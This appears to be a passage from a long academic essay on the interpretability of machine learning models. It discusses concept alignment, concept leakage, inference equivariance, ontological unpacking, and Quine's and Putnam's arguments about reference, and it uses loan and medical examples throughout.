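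In Broniatowski's medical example, understanding a model's output requires more than knowing what its terms refer to. The model estimates that a patient has a 5–10% chance of a bacterial infection and recommends against antibiotics. The patient may know what bacteria, infections and probabilities are and still not see why this matters. Broniatowski's interpretation adds that antibiotics almost certainly wouldn't help, that they could cause uncomfortable side effects, and that unnecessary use could harm others by promoting resistance. He also notes that a novice would probably think a classifier with 26.7% accuracy on a two-way choice was nearly useless, while a computer scientist would see that reversing its answers would make it 73.3% accurate. The novice may know what "accuracy" refers to. The semantic account covers only reference, so a model that satisfies it may still leave people unsure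 what to do with its output.

### Finding out what a familiar term refers to

Even familiar words can have unclear referents. Guizzardi and Guarino discuss a well-known example of a counterfactual explanation, in which a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her annual income was £30,000 and would have approved it if she had earned £45,000. They warn that terms such as "annual income" can be very hard to interpret, especially in social and legal matters. The bank might mean income before or after tax, with or without her partner's salary. They also mention that, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, whether the tenants of the World Trade Center should receive $3.5 billion or $7 billion depended on the meaning of "occurrence".

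Guizzardi and Guarino propose a method for answering such questions, which they call ontological unpacking. It consists of identifying, for each statement in a description, the things in the world that would make it true, which they call truthmakers. For example, the Amsterdam subway map shows that De Pijp lies between Europaplein and Vijzelgracht on line 52. The truthmakers of this statement are the stations and the line, with their properties and relations. Guarino (2026), in *Ontological Analysis as a Search for Truthmakers*, uses the same idea to decide what belongs in an ontology, which should include the entities that make our propositions true.

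Guizzardi and Guarino's main example is a diagram for a medical database. It shows people and healthcare providers, with one line for the relation between a person and a provider who treats them, and another for the relation between two people when one has a more serious medical condition. They first ask what would make it true that Paul has a more serious condition than John. On a simple assumption, it is true if Paul has a condition that is more severe than all of John's. This doesn't require any real connection between the two men. The relation between them derives from a relation between their conditions, which derives from the order of levels on a scale of severity.

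The relation between John and the hospital that treats him is different. John and the hospital could both exist without the hospital treating him, so something else has to connect them. For Guizzardi and Guarino, this is a treatment, a bundle of commitments and claims that the two parties have towards each other. The original diagram allowed several providers to treat one person, but it didn't specify whether they shared one treatment or each provided a separate one. Adding treatments to the diagram resolves this ambiguity.

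Another database designer might accept the original diagram but think of treatments as past events. "Patient" would then refer to someone who has taken part in such an event, rather than someone now under a provider's care, and providers could be individual doctors as well as organisations. Two hospitals could therefore both accept the diagram but use "patient" for different groups of people. If engineers trained a model on both hospitals' records, its variable "patient" would look familiar but have no single referent.

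Software can help find such problems by generating situations consistent with a diagram. In one situation generated from the second version of the medical diagram, the same person is both the patient and the provider in a single treatment. Whoever drew the diagram may never have thought of this possibility. Guizzardi and Guarino cite evidence that modellers have trouble imagining all the situations that a nontrivial diagram permits.

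They conclude that people shouldn't call rule sets and decision trees "inherently interpretable". Symbolic models need explanation too, even when they are small diagrams of familiar domains. Researchers overlook this when they treat producing a rule set as explaining a network. Guizzardi, in *Data semantics, explanation and interoperability*, describes such models as the beginning of the road to explanation rather than the end. This criticism also applies to the short named rule in the table if the bank hasn't settled what "income" means.

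The criticism is easy to overstate. People use the word "income" successfully without having decided every borderline case, and the question about a partner's salary doesn't arise for an applicant who lives alone. Unpacking a term seems most useful when its different readings would lead to different decisions. Guizzardi and Guarino acknowledge that unpacking typically makes a model larger and more detailed, while a good explanation should reduce complexity, so they recommend summarising the result for the person who asked. Clarifying what a model's terms refer to can therefore make the model as a whole harder to comprehend.

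They are more pessimistic about neural networks. They agree with Saba, another critic of such networks, that a single hidden unit (one of the many small calculations between a network's input and output) cannot by itself refer to anything that people can conceptually understand. If this is right, a network whose hidden units count among its symbols fails the first or second condition of the semantic account. But this claim is only about individual units, so it leaves open whether a pattern across many units could stand for something.

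### Defining a thing and recognising it

The semantic account still needs to explain what it takes to know what a term stands for. Philosophers of language distinguish two abilities. Inferential competence is the ability to relate a term to other terms, for instance to infer from "Ann defaulted on her loan" that Ann had borrowed money. Referential competence is the ability to apply a term to things in the world, for instance to tell from Ann's bank statements whether she defaulted.

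A person can draw correct inferences from a term's definition without being able to recognise what the term refers to. *The TripleA Principle* (Vogt, Frühstückl and Alamenciak, 2026) gives the example of the cell nucleus, which a reference ontology for anatomy defines as an organelle whose direct parts are a nuclear membrane and a nuclear matrix. Somebody who had memorised this definition could reason from it correctly but might not be able to find a nucleus under a microscope. They would also need criteria for recognising one, and these depend on the method. A nucleus appears as a compartment with a granular inside under a bright-field microscope, and as a membrane-bound compartment with scattered dense clusters under an electron microscope after staining with heavy metals. Knowing the definition helps even less with recognising a theoretical term like "phylogenetic relatedness" (how closely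 organisms are related by descent), since nobody can observe it just by looking.

Ontologies in the computing sense mostly support inferential competence. Suppose all the terms in an ontology were anonymous. A reader could learn that every x₃ is an x₇ and that no x₇ is an x₁₂, and correctly infer that no x₃ is an x₁₂, without finding out what any of these things were. She would be no better off than the reader of the short anonymous loan rule. Attaching an ontology to a model therefore helps only people who can already connect some of the ontology's terms with things in the world.

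On the other hand, requiring referential competence with every term would be too strict. We all use many words for things we would need a specialist to identify. A patient can know what a liver is and why she needs one without being able to find hers on a scan. Nobody can point to a probability of default, but a loan officer can learn what evidence bears on it.

A more reasonable requirement is that people have enough of each ability for their purpose. A radiologist checking whether a model was right to report a lesion must be able to recognise lesions. Her patient may only need to know what a lesion is and what usually follows from having one. Whether the model is interpretable would then depend on who the person is and what they want to do with it.

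People can understand a word well and still be wrong about what it stands for in a particular model. An abstract interpretation, as *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* defines it, only attaches labels to parts of the model's structure, regardless of what those parts compute. A bank could label x₇ "income" when the column contained each applicant's rent. Its loan officers would know what income is and could find it on a payslip, but they would misunderstand every rule that used the label.

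## How can one check that a model and a person mean the same by a term?

A loan officer can discover that x₇ contains rents by comparing the column with a few payslips. The units inside a neural network are harder to check because their values don't come from documents. Engineers may label a unit "income" because it usually rises with income, even though it also responds to the applicant's age. Several researchers have tried to devise a formal test of whether such a label is right for a given reader.

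Their tests apply most directly to concept-based models. Such a model first turns its input, such as a photograph, into scores for named concepts, then computes its answer from those scores, often with a linear formula. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) illustrates the appeal of this design with a picture of a red sports car that a classifier labels "positive". A saliency map can highlight the car's pixels, but it doesn't show whether the classifier relied on the car being red, being sporty, or being a car. A score for "red" would help settle this, provided it measures what the reader means by "red".

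Researchers usually check a model's concept scores by measuring concept accuracy, how often the scores match the labels in a dataset. Marconato and colleagues object that a score can match the labels and still carry other information. The people who labelled the data may also use words differently from the reader. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which most patients don't understand.

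### Turning one knob at a time

Marconato and colleagues describe communication between a person and a model with three sets of variables. The generative factors G are the things in the world that cause the input, such as a picture or record. The machine's representation M is the set of numbers the model computes from that input. The person's vocabulary H is the set of concepts she applies to the same input. H can leave out much of G, since most people know nothing about the biological processes that make an apple look ripe. H can also contain concepts that are not in G, such as redness, which on their view people find useful although it does not cause the apple's appearance. They treat everything in H as understandable by definition, so they do not have to define what it is to understand a concept.

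A person can test whether one of her words fits one of the model's units. She can imagine having a knob for each of her concepts, where each knob changes the object only in that respect. If turning the "size" knob moves a unit in a predictable direction, and no other knob affects that unit, she can safely call it "size".

Marconato and colleagues first define alignment for generative factors that people understand, then apply the same definition to the person's own concepts. For every unit M_j that people are supposed to read, there must be one concept H_i such that M_j = μ(H_i, N), where N is random noise, and two conditions must hold.

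- *No mixing*: as long as H_i stays fixed, changing anything else does not affect M_j.
- *Monotonicity*: as H_i increases, the average value of M_j either always increases or always decreases.

Suppose a loan officer's concepts are the number of late payments, L, and the applicant's age, A. The table shows three noise-free units that a network might contain.

| Unit | Value for L = 0, 1, 2, 3 at age 30 | Value for L = 0, 1, 2, 3 at age 60 | Aligned with "late payments"? |
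|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ = 10 − 2L | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 10, 8, 6, 4 | Yes |
| U₂ = L + A/10 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | No, it mixes in age |
| U₃, a scrambled count | 2, 0, 3, 1 | 2, 0, 3, 1 | No, it is not monotonic |

U₁ falls as late payments rise, but the officer can learn to read it because it does so consistently. She can't do this with U₂, because a value of 6 could mean three late payments at age 30 or none at age 60. U₃ depends only on late payments, but its values change erratically as late payments rise.

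Researchers had often hoped that disentangled representations, in which each unit carries information about at most one factor, would also be interpretable. Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement is equivalent to their first condition. U₃ satisfies this condition, so disentanglement is not enough for alignment. The officer might still read U₃ with a lookup table of four entries, because it encodes a short count, but this would not work for a continuous quantity whose values a network has shuffled arbitrarily. Monotonicity is a cautious requirement that guarantees readability but excludes a few units that people could read anyway.

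Real concepts often influence one another. Heating metal also changes its colour, for example, so a change in temperature should also change the value of the model's colour unit. To allow for such cases, Marconato and colleagues also define alignment for blocks of concepts. A model may mix the concepts within a block, for instance by representing an object's position as a distance and an angle instead of two coordinates, as long as a person can anticipate how a change in the block will affect the model's numbers. They write that this depends on the person's knowledge and cognitive limits, and that user studies can assess it. In the general case, then, alignment includes a small comprehension test, similar to the one Muggleton and colleagues proposed for whole programs.

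Alignment also doesn't guarantee that changing one of the model's variables will have the effect a person expects. A network might compute the temperature unit and the colour unit separately from the picture, and both could be aligned. If an engineer then raised the temperature unit by hand, the colour unit would stay the same, whereas heating the real metal would change both its temperature and its colour. For such experiments, Marconato and colleagues also require the causal relations among the model's variables to match those among the person's concepts.

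### When a score carries more than its name

Concept leakage occurs when a named concept in a model carries information beyond what the name means to the person. Suppose a fourth unit outputs L for applicants under 65 and L + 0.1 for everyone else. Its output always rounds to the right count, so its concept accuracy is perfect. But the decimal place shows whether the applicant is 65 or older. A model that officially used only "late payments" could therefore treat older people differently, and an officer who trusted the name would not suspect it.

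Marconato and colleagues measure leakage by trying to predict something that the concepts should not reveal. They take the best possible predictor that uses the concept scores and the best possible one that doesn't, and average the logarithm of the probability that each assigns to the right answer. Leakage, Λ, is the first average minus the second. If half the applicants are 65 or older, the best predictor without the scores assigns each answer a probability of 0.5, and log₂ 0.5 = −1. A predictor that uses the decimal place assigns the right answer a probability of 1, and log₂ 1 = 0. So Λ = 0 − (−1) = 1 bit, the maximum when there are two possible answers. The count without the decimal place would give Λ = 0.

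That last figure assumes that age and late payments are unrelated. If older people tended to pay on time, even a perfectly clean count would carry some information about age. Under the definition, the experimenter sets the hidden factor independently of everything else, which breaks such correlations. This is easy with simulated data but much harder with real loan files, because no one can change an applicant's age and leave her payment history as it was.

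Marconato and colleagues give an example that uses simulated pictures of white shapes on a black background. Researchers train a model to recognise shape and size from pictures in which the shape is always in the centre, and then move the shapes towards the top-right or bottom-left corner. Neither shape nor size reveals the corner, but a second model can predict it from the first model's shape and size scores with better than random accuracy, even when the first model was trained with full labels for both. Marconato and colleagues attribute this to the lack of off-centre shapes in the training pictures, which meant that the first model never learned to keep position out of its other scores.

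Leakage can also occur on familiar data. If a model scores pictures only for "fur" and "tail", its scores shouldn't distinguish cats from dogs, but sometimes they do. Havasi and co-authors attribute this to scoring yes-or-no concepts with continuous numbers, which leave room for extra information. Marconato and colleagues reply that the cause is a failure to separate the concepts from one another, and prove that leakage is zero when they are separated. Both explanations are partly right in the late-payments example. Rounding the score would remove the leak, but a score with decimals needn't contain any information about age.

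An aligned representation cannot leak, but some unaligned ones don't leak either, as U₃ shows. An engineer therefore can't test for leakage instead of testing for alignment.

To measure alignment, researchers can fit a linear formula that predicts the person's concepts from the units, and check that each unit helps predict only one concept. This test wrongly gives a low score to a unit that always rises with its concept but not in a straight line. Marconato and colleagues prefer to test the two conditions separately. They measure how much a unit changes when other factors change, then check whether larger changes in a concept go with larger changes in the model's numbers. They acknowledge that none of the existing measures suits concepts that influence one another.

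### Reaching the same conclusion

In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero and colleagues instead compare the conclusions that the model and the person reach. Let m be the model, h the person's own way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's symbols into hers. The model is interpretable for her if, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

A person can compare two ways of reaching an answer. In the first, the model computes its output and she translates it into her own terms. In the second, she translates the input and works out the answer herself. If both always give the same answer, the model has what the paper calls inference equivariance. The idea adapts a definition from logic, on which one theory is interpretable in another if a translation turns every theorem of the first into a theorem of the second.

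In the paper's example, a model receives two numbers about a picture of a digit, either 0 or 1. The person translates the first number as "is a one", the second as "is red" and the output as "is even". For a zero that is not red, the model receives (0, 0) and returns 1, which she translates as "even". If she instead translates the input first, she gets "not a one, not red" and also concludes "even".

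It follows that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a person who reasons in a matching way. If the two routes agree only for some inputs, the model is partly interpretable. Checking all inputs is usually impossible, since a picture of 100 black or white pixels already has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. (The paper puts this above the number of atoms in the observable universe, but reaching the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ would take about 266 pixels.)

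Barbiero and colleagues reduce the work by checking concepts instead of pixels. If ten yes-or-no concepts contain everything in the picture that matters to the output, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to check in the step from concepts to output. Someone still has to examine the pictures themselves to check that the model assigns the concepts to the right pictures.

Checking the equation alone won't reveal every mistake about meaning. Suppose a model refuses a loan if c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 1, where c₁ stands for a low income and c₂ for a missed payment. A loan officer who mixes up the two labels will still predict all the model's decisions correctly, because "a and b" is true in the same cases as "b and a". But if an applicant with a low income and no missed payments asks what the bank has recorded about her, the officer will wrongly tell her that she missed a payment.

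A stricter version of the definition can catch this error by requiring that the model and the person start from the same object and that the model's concepts, once translated, match those the person assigns for herself. The first applicant with only one of the two problems would then expose the swapped labels. The added requirement tests for shared meaning, whereas the original equation mainly tests whether the person can predict the model.

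Even then, a model's labels can mislead. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model with Latin labels in which "unum" (one) is active for pictures of zero and "nulla" (none) is not. Translating "unum" as "zero" makes the labels fit the pictures, but a reader who knew Latin would take an active "unum" to mean one. They note that data often allow several such assignments, so the engineer needs more information to choose one. The engineer can fix the translation before training, or find the best match afterwards and relabel the concepts.

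### Does this cover the older definitions?

Barbiero and colleagues claim that inference equivariance includes the informal definitions of interpretability from Biran and Cotton and from Miller. They take Biran and Cotton to mean that a human can understand a system's operations. They say equivariance expresses this directly if understanding means knowing which output follows from which input. If understanding instead means knowing what the parameters do, the person can treat the parameters as further inputs and apply the same test.

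Miller's definition concerns the cause of a decision. The paper's argument about it uses the Markov blanket of the output, a set of variables that, once known, makes all others irrelevant to the output. In a concept-based model, this set consists of the concepts and the parameters, which are also the output's only direct causes. Someone who can predict the output for every setting of these variables therefore knows how it depends on its causes.

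This is convincing for a person who can predict every case, because she can say what the model would have done if any concept had been different, as the counterfactual view of causation requires. But under Miller's definition, a refused applicant also has some understanding of the decision if she learns only that a debt ratio of 35% would have been enough. She can't predict the bank's decisions about other people, or about herself if her income changed. Under equivariance, the forest would be interpretable to her on a handful of inputs. That fits Miller's view that interpretability comes in degrees, but it measures the degree by how many cases she can predict, while Miller's definition measures it by how well she understands the one she asked about.

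Barbiero and colleagues also say that they capture Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's requirement that a user predict a method's results correctly and efficiently. But nothing in their equation corresponds to "efficiently", so an actuary who needed a week to work out one of the forest's decisions by hand would still satisfy it.

They criticize the causal approach that Marconato and colleagues discuss mainly for assuming too much, including a full causal model and access to the factors that generated the data. Inference equivariance needs neither. However, those assumptions let a person change one factor at a time, and without doing so, a mismatch like the swapped labels can go unnoticed.

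### Meaning as what raises a score

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, by Barbiero and colleagues, turns its three premises (shared concepts, an output determined by those concepts, and combinations the user can reason about) into conditions a computer can check.

For the first premise, the paper defines what a word means to a person by the changes that make it apply more. A single score of 1.3 for an apple's size doesn't show what a person means by "size", but a score that rises whenever someone enlarges the apple is evidence of what she means. Let c_h(z) be her score for an object z. The meaning of the word is the set of all transformations g for which c_h(g(z)) > c_h(z) for every object z. The model preserves the meaning if all these transformations also raise its own score, so that c(g(z)) > c(z). The two scores need not rise by the same amount, because even people who agree about size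 may use different units.

In practice, researchers can use any two objects as a "before" and an "after". If the person finds one apple rounder than another, the model must give the rounder apple a higher score for "round". For a yes-or-no property, everything that has it must score higher than everything that lacks it.

A model's scores can be nearly right and still be in the wrong order. In a controlled experiment, Barbiero and colleagues assigned random scores to points, in place of a person's scores, and trained an ordinary network to reproduce them. This network had a lower average error than two networks designed to respect the order, but it ranked some pairs the wrong way round. The result supports Marconato and colleagues' complaint about concept accuracy, though the fault here is a different one.

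The two definitions of alignment disagree about some of the units described earlier. U₁, which falls as late payments rise, is aligned for Marconato and colleagues but fails here because the score has to go up. This is a minor problem, since the engineer could reverse the sign. The leaky unit is a more serious problem. It passes because an applicant with more late payments than another always scores at least 0.9 higher. But the condition doesn't cover pairs of applicants whom the officer regards as equal, which are exactly the pairs where the extra 0.1 shows up.

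The second condition doesn't rule this out. It requires the output to stay the same whenever the model's concept scores do, but a change of age alters the leaky score. A linear formula that uses this score would also satisfy the third condition for a user who understands linear formulas. So a model can meet all three conditions as the paper formalises them and still treat people differently because of their age, through a score labelled as late payments. Barbiero and colleagues had called concept leakage "always undesirable" in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, so they would presumably want to exclude this case.

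The paper measures violations of the second premise on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing the directions in which small changes to the input affect the output with those in which they affect the concepts. Suppose an output responds equally to income and postcode, on comparable scales, and income is the only concept. The output's direction is then (1, 1)/√2 and the concept's is (1, 0). The square of their inner product is 1/2, so the violation is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If the output ignored the postcode, the violation would be 0.

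The third premise requires a description of the functions that a user can handle, and the paper describes them by the operations that leave them unchanged. For example, averaging a linear function's values at equal distances on either side of a point always gives its value at that point. The function c² fails this test, since at c = 3 the average of 2² and 4² is 10, not 9. For any of the three conditions, an engineer can penalize violations during training, which makes them less likely, or choose an architecture that rules them out.

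These conditions imply that familiar transparent models are not interpretable by themselves. Barbiero and colleagues point out that anyone who treats linear models and decision trees as interpretable merely assumes that the inputs mean what the user takes them to mean. This assumption fails for pixels and would fail for the short loan rule with anonymous variables. Lisboa and colleagues, however, rated linear models and decision trees as grounded without any condition on their inputs.

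### Tests on existing models

Barbiero and colleagues tested the first premise on three vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. Engineers often have such models label concepts instead of paying people to do it. The researchers took a picture of a handwritten digit and made a series of copies, each redder than the last. For CLIP, they measured how closely each picture matched the word "red". They showed Moondream2 and Qwen2 two pictures side by side and asked which was redder, taking the majority of three answers.

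The three models disagreed with one another in most cases and differed considerably from the true order. Moondream2 and Qwen2 could change their answer when the same two pictures swapped places, so they had no consistent ranking. The researchers then repaired Moondream2's ranking without retraining it. They made a set of reference pictures ordered by redness, matched each test picture to the most similar reference picture in the model's internal representation, and ranked the test pictures by these matches, which gave a perfect ranking. Moondream2 evidently represented the information about redness but lost it while producing an answer. However, the test covered only one concept, on copies of one picture, and the researchers supplied the order of the reference pictures.

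Two further experiments concerned the second premise. Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of apparent reasoning steps, before they answer. The researchers repeatedly prompted Qwen2.5 to answer with a chain of thought and measured how much the answer depended on it. The violation of this dependence was consistently above 0.8, which suggests that the answer depended mostly on other things. A reader may therefore know what every term in the steps refers to and still learn little about how the model reached its answer.

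Steerling-8B did much better. It is a language model whose builders organised its internal representation into about 33,000 concepts that they had defined with labelled data and about 101,000 that it learned on its own. The researchers left out the second group and added the labelled concepts one by one, the most active first. The violation fell below 0.1 with about 500 of them, which is only about 1.5% of the labelled concepts but still far too many for anyone to keep in mind. When the researchers switched off all but the 16 most active concepts, the prediction depended on exactly those 16 but became less accurate.

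### Does shared meaning cost accuracy?

The abstract of *The Standard Interpretable Model* claims that language models built on its principles match opaque ones "without making any compromise on interpretability". But according to part of the paper's own theory, concepts computed from an input can't contain more information about the right answer than the input does, and they usually contain less. When they contain less, a model that uses only the concepts must do worse than the best model that uses the whole input.

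The proposed solution is to add a second part, called a residual, which may use anything in the input. In the simplest case the whole model is

f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z),

where F uses only the concepts and r is the residual. Two requirements protect F. During training, r may learn from F's mistakes but may not influence F, so that switching r off leaves exactly the model that F would have been if trained alone. And changing a concept must change the output of the whole model by the same amount as it changes F. If making an apple less round lowers F's score for "apple" by 0.5, it must lower the full model's score by 0.5 too.

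To test this, Barbiero and colleagues trained five GPT-2-type language models from scratch on simple short stories, with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). One was an ordinary opaque model. The other four used 623 automatically extracted concepts and differed in their residual.

The models were compared by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. The model without a residual had a perplexity more than ten times that of the opaque model. Adding a residual removed most of this difference, and the protected residual did best of all. All four models recognised the concepts accurately.

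The protected residual also kept more of the concepts' influence on the next token. Changing a concept had only about a third as much effect with an unprotected residual as with no residual, and protecting the residual roughly doubled that effect. With the protected residual, turning a group of related concepts from fully off to fully on more than doubled the probability of their associated tokens, about the same increase as in the model without a residual.

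These results support a narrower claim than the one in the abstract, because closing "most of the gap" falls short of a match. With its residual r switched off, the best model did about as badly as the one that never had a residual, so much of its ability to predict came from r, whose contents have no names. Barbiero and colleagues still credit the combined model with satisfying the second premise by design, presumably because anyone can switch r off and examine F. But the model someone would use has r switched on, and its output can change while all the concepts stay the same, so a user would know which way each concept pushes a prediction but not what else affects it.

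Rudin claims that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, but she means models that people can follow throughout. The story experiment gives some evidence against extending her claim to language, at least with 623 concepts and a linear formula. A richer vocabulary of concepts might narrow the accuracy gap, but it would also give the user more to keep track of.

### Where the person's meanings come from

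All three frameworks compare a model with a person, so they need data about what the person means, but in practice researchers usually substitute something else for the person.

| Framework | What it assumes about the person | What engineers use in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Marconato and colleagues | She has a vocabulary of concepts, all of which she understands | Labels from crowd workers, online collections or language models |
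| Barbiero and colleagues, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* | She has her own way of drawing conclusions, and a translation connects her terms with the model's | A reference set of concept labels, which the model learns to match |
| Barbiero and colleagues, *The Standard Interpretable Model* | She has a fixed vocabulary, a score for each concept and a class of functions she can reason about | Known quantities such as the redness of a picture, automatic labels, and a choice of function such as a linear one |

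Barbiero and colleagues argue that this division of labour is legitimate. Researchers should use studies of people to choose the premises, but once they have fixed the premises, whether a model satisfies them is a mathematical fact that needs no further study. This is correct, but the person's scores also have to be fixed, and they are facts about her. The vision-language experiment shows that three models fail to track the redness of the pixels. It doesn't show whether a particular viewer would rank the pictures by pixel redness, although most people probably would. For "creditworthy" or "suspicious lesion", there is no pixel value to use in place of a person's scores.

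Marconato and colleagues are more worried about this. They warn that general-purpose labels can omit a concept the person needs or blend several meanings of a word, and cannot guarantee alignment with any particular person. They make the same criticism of their own model, GlanceNets, because it aligns its concepts with the factors that generated the data rather than with anyone's vocabulary, though they describe it as the only concept-based model they know of that explicitly aims at alignment. They suggest training on general labels first and then adjusting the model with a few labels from the person, perhaps asking only about the concepts that seem least aligned.

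The number of questions she has to answer depends on the model. If its units are already aligned with her concepts, changing each concept once reveals the matching unit, so ten concepts take about ten trials. If the model mixes ten yes-or-no concepts in a complicated way, recovering them could take up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labelled examples. Explaining an ordinary network in a particular person's terms after training may therefore take far more of her time than checking a model built to use those terms.

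Marconato and colleagues observe that people often communicate successfully without fully agreeing on what their words mean, and that a model and a person need to agree only on the concepts that appear in explanations. For a model that sorts apples into ripe and unripe, it is enough that both mean the same by "red", even if they differ on "blue". How much misalignment is tolerable depends on the application.

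A loan officer could run a small version of the test in an afternoon. For each pair of applicants, she would judge which one had kept up payments worse, and an engineer would check that the model's scores put them in the same order. To catch the leaky unit, whose score also depends on age, she would need to include pairs of applicants she considers equally reliable but who differ in age. The engineer would then check that the model gives both applicants in each of these pairs the same score.

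## Is reference to familiar things enough?

Under the semantic account, a loan rule with a thousand conditions is interpretable if the loan officer knows what each condition is about, even though she can't work out what the rule will decide. The account's defenders therefore need a limit on how long a rule can be, preferably one that doesn't depend on what people can comprehend.

### Can the account limit a model's length?

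They could limit a rule to at most ten conditions. Anyone can count conditions, so applying the limit takes no theory of comprehension. But the only reason to choose ten rather than ten thousand is that people can keep about ten conditions in mind, so the definition would still depend on what people can comprehend.

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues express the limit mathematically, for example with the averaging test that linear formulas pass. A linear formula passes this test whether it has two inputs or a thousand, so the test restricts the formula's shape but not its length. They also list a condition for sparse models, which requires that changing a particular concept not affect the output. An engineer could impose this condition on 990 of a thousand concepts, but would first have to decide that ten was the right number to keep. Barbiero and colleagues take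 the limits of the user's comprehension as a premise, before they introduce any mathematics.

A defender might try to derive the limit from reference itself. The bank could sort its thousand conditions under ten headings, such as "unstable income", divide each heading into ten narrower ones, and put ten conditions under each of those. The officer would never read more than ten items at a time, and every heading would name something she recognised. If the account required familiar headings at every level, it would exclude rules whose conditions fall into no recognisable groups. Familiar headings probably explain why people manage some long documents, such as tax codes, better than others.

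But it doesn't provide a limit. The bank could put all thousand conditions directly under the single heading "bad risk", which is also a familiar term. Ruling this out requires a maximum number of items per heading, and that number again depends on how much people can handle. A limit on length can therefore be added to the semantic account, but it doesn't follow from it. With this limit, the account relies on a fairly narrow kind of comprehension, the ability to work out what follows from a combination of terms one already knows. Experimenters can measure that ability by asking people to predict a model's output.

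### Is "meaningful" any clearer than "comprehensible"?

Those who criticize "comprehensible" as undefined are open to the same criticism for using "meaningful to a subject". The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought semantics lagged behind the study of syntax because the everyday concept of meaning was "in much worse shape" than that of syntax.

The complaint is stronger against some parts of the semantic account than others. People can often specify what a symbol refers to without mentioning anyone's understanding. If a clerk filled column x₇ by copying incomes from payslips, x₇ stands for income even if nobody at the bank can read the database. Whether the loan officer believes that income exists is a fact about her, but a researcher could establish it without showing her the model. However, the account also requires her to know that x₇ stands for income, and knowing what a symbol stands for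 means understanding it.

The account therefore explains understanding a model partly in terms of understanding words. This isn't circular, because the officer understood "income" before she saw the model, and a colleague can test this by handing her some payslips. The account also makes some progress, since people disagree much less about whether someone understands "income" than about whether she understands a forest of 500 trees. But anyone who rejects Miller's definition merely because it leaves "understand" undefined has to reject the semantic account for the same reason.

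Ontology engineers also face this difficulty. Barton, Fabry and Ethier, in *Meaning holism and indeterminacy of reference in ontologies*, quote Guarino and his co-authors, who want an ontology's basic terms to be "generally understood", and Neuhaus, who wants users to "grasp its intended interpretation". Barton and his co-authors ask how anyone could establish that people understand a term as intended, since we usually check whether others have understood a word by using more words.

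### Quine's rabbit and Putnam's permutation

The officer could sort payslips to show what she means. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that such behaviour doesn't settle what a word refers to. He imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker points at it and says "gavagai". The word might refer to the rabbit, to a part of the rabbit, or to the rabbit's history. Further pointing doesn't help, because whoever points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but only after translating the word for "same", and different translations of both words could fit the same answers. Quine concluded that several translations could fit everything the speakers do, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

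The bank's vocabulary is ambiguous in the same way. "Missed payment" could refer to a borrower's failure to pay or to a month in which the account was short. If one payment is due each month, officers who use the term differently will always get the same count.

Putnam's argument is more general, because it applies to all the terms of a language at once. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda, 1997) illustrates it with three words and five individuals, but three loan applicants are enough. Suppose Ann and Cara own homes, Ben has defaulted, and Ann guarantees Ben's loan. A permutation is a rule that sends each member of a group to a member of the same group, possibly itself, with no two sent to the same member. One permutation of the applicants sends Ann to Ben, Ben to Cara and Cara to Ann. Applying it to the referent of every symbol gives a second interpretation.

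| Symbol | Ordinary referent | Permuted referent |
|---|---|---|
| "ann" | Ann | Ben |
| "ben" | Ben | Cara |
| "cara" | Cara | Ann |
| "is a homeowner" | Ann and Cara | Ben and Ann |
| "has defaulted" | Ben | Cara |
| "guarantees the loan of" | Ann for Ben | Ben for Cara |

The sentence "ben has defaulted" is true on the ordinary interpretation because Ben has defaulted. It is also true on the permuted interpretation, where "ben" stands for Cara and "has defaulted" applies to Cara. "ben is a homeowner" is false on both. "ann guarantees the loan of ben" is true on both, since on the permuted interpretation "ann" stands for Ben, "ben" stands for Cara, and the permuted relation holds between them.

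This works for every sentence. Let π be the permutation and I the ordinary interpretation. On the permuted interpretation, a name a stands for π(I(a)), and a predicate P applies to exactly the people π(x) with x in I(P). Because π never sends two people to the same person, P applies to π(I(a)) on the permuted interpretation exactly when I(a) is in I(P). Sentences built with "and", "not", "every" and "some" therefore keep their truth values too. So a complete list of the true sentences about the applicants would not determine whom "ben" refers to.

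Guarino's definition of a concept includes what a word would apply to in other possible worlds, but Putnam extended the argument to show that this does not exclude the permuted interpretation. He defined "cat*" to apply to cherries in any world where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, and to cats in any world where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree. "Mat*" applies to trees in the first kind of world and to mats in the second. In all other worlds, he chose referents that make "a cat* is on a mat*" false. The sentence is therefore true in exactly the same possible worlds as "a cat is on a mat", although its words refer to different things.

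The natural reply is that causes connect words with things. The bank's record "ben" stands for Ben because Ben filled in the form and his payments produced the entries. Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference only adds more sentences, and that he could reinterpret "causes" like any other word. Defenders of the causal theory respond that the causal connection itself fixes the reference, whether or not anyone states a theory about it. This response seems right to many philosophers, but they still have to explain which of a word's many causes is its referent.

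In *Putnam's Paradox*, David Lewis set out to show where the argument fails. He relied on a different constraint, that some properties are more natural than others and so are better candidates for reference. In a bank with a million customers, the borrowers who have defaulted share a real similarity, but a permutation would assign the word "defaulted" to a scattered group of people with no such similarity.

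Putnam did not believe that reference is so indeterminate. According to *the model theoretic argument*, an entry in the online philosophy index PhilPapers, he meant the argument as a reductio of metaphysical realism, roughly the view that truth is correspondence with a world that exists independently of our minds.

If Putnam's argument showed that no term has a definite referent, no model could satisfy the semantic account, but English words would lack definite referents too. An applicant who hears that her debt ratio caused the refusal understands this only if "debt ratio" refers to something, so the argument would also undermine Miller's definition and is a poor reason to prefer one account to the other. It still supports the weaker conclusion that accepting all the same sentences doesn't prove that two people mean the same things by them.

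### What narrows the choice

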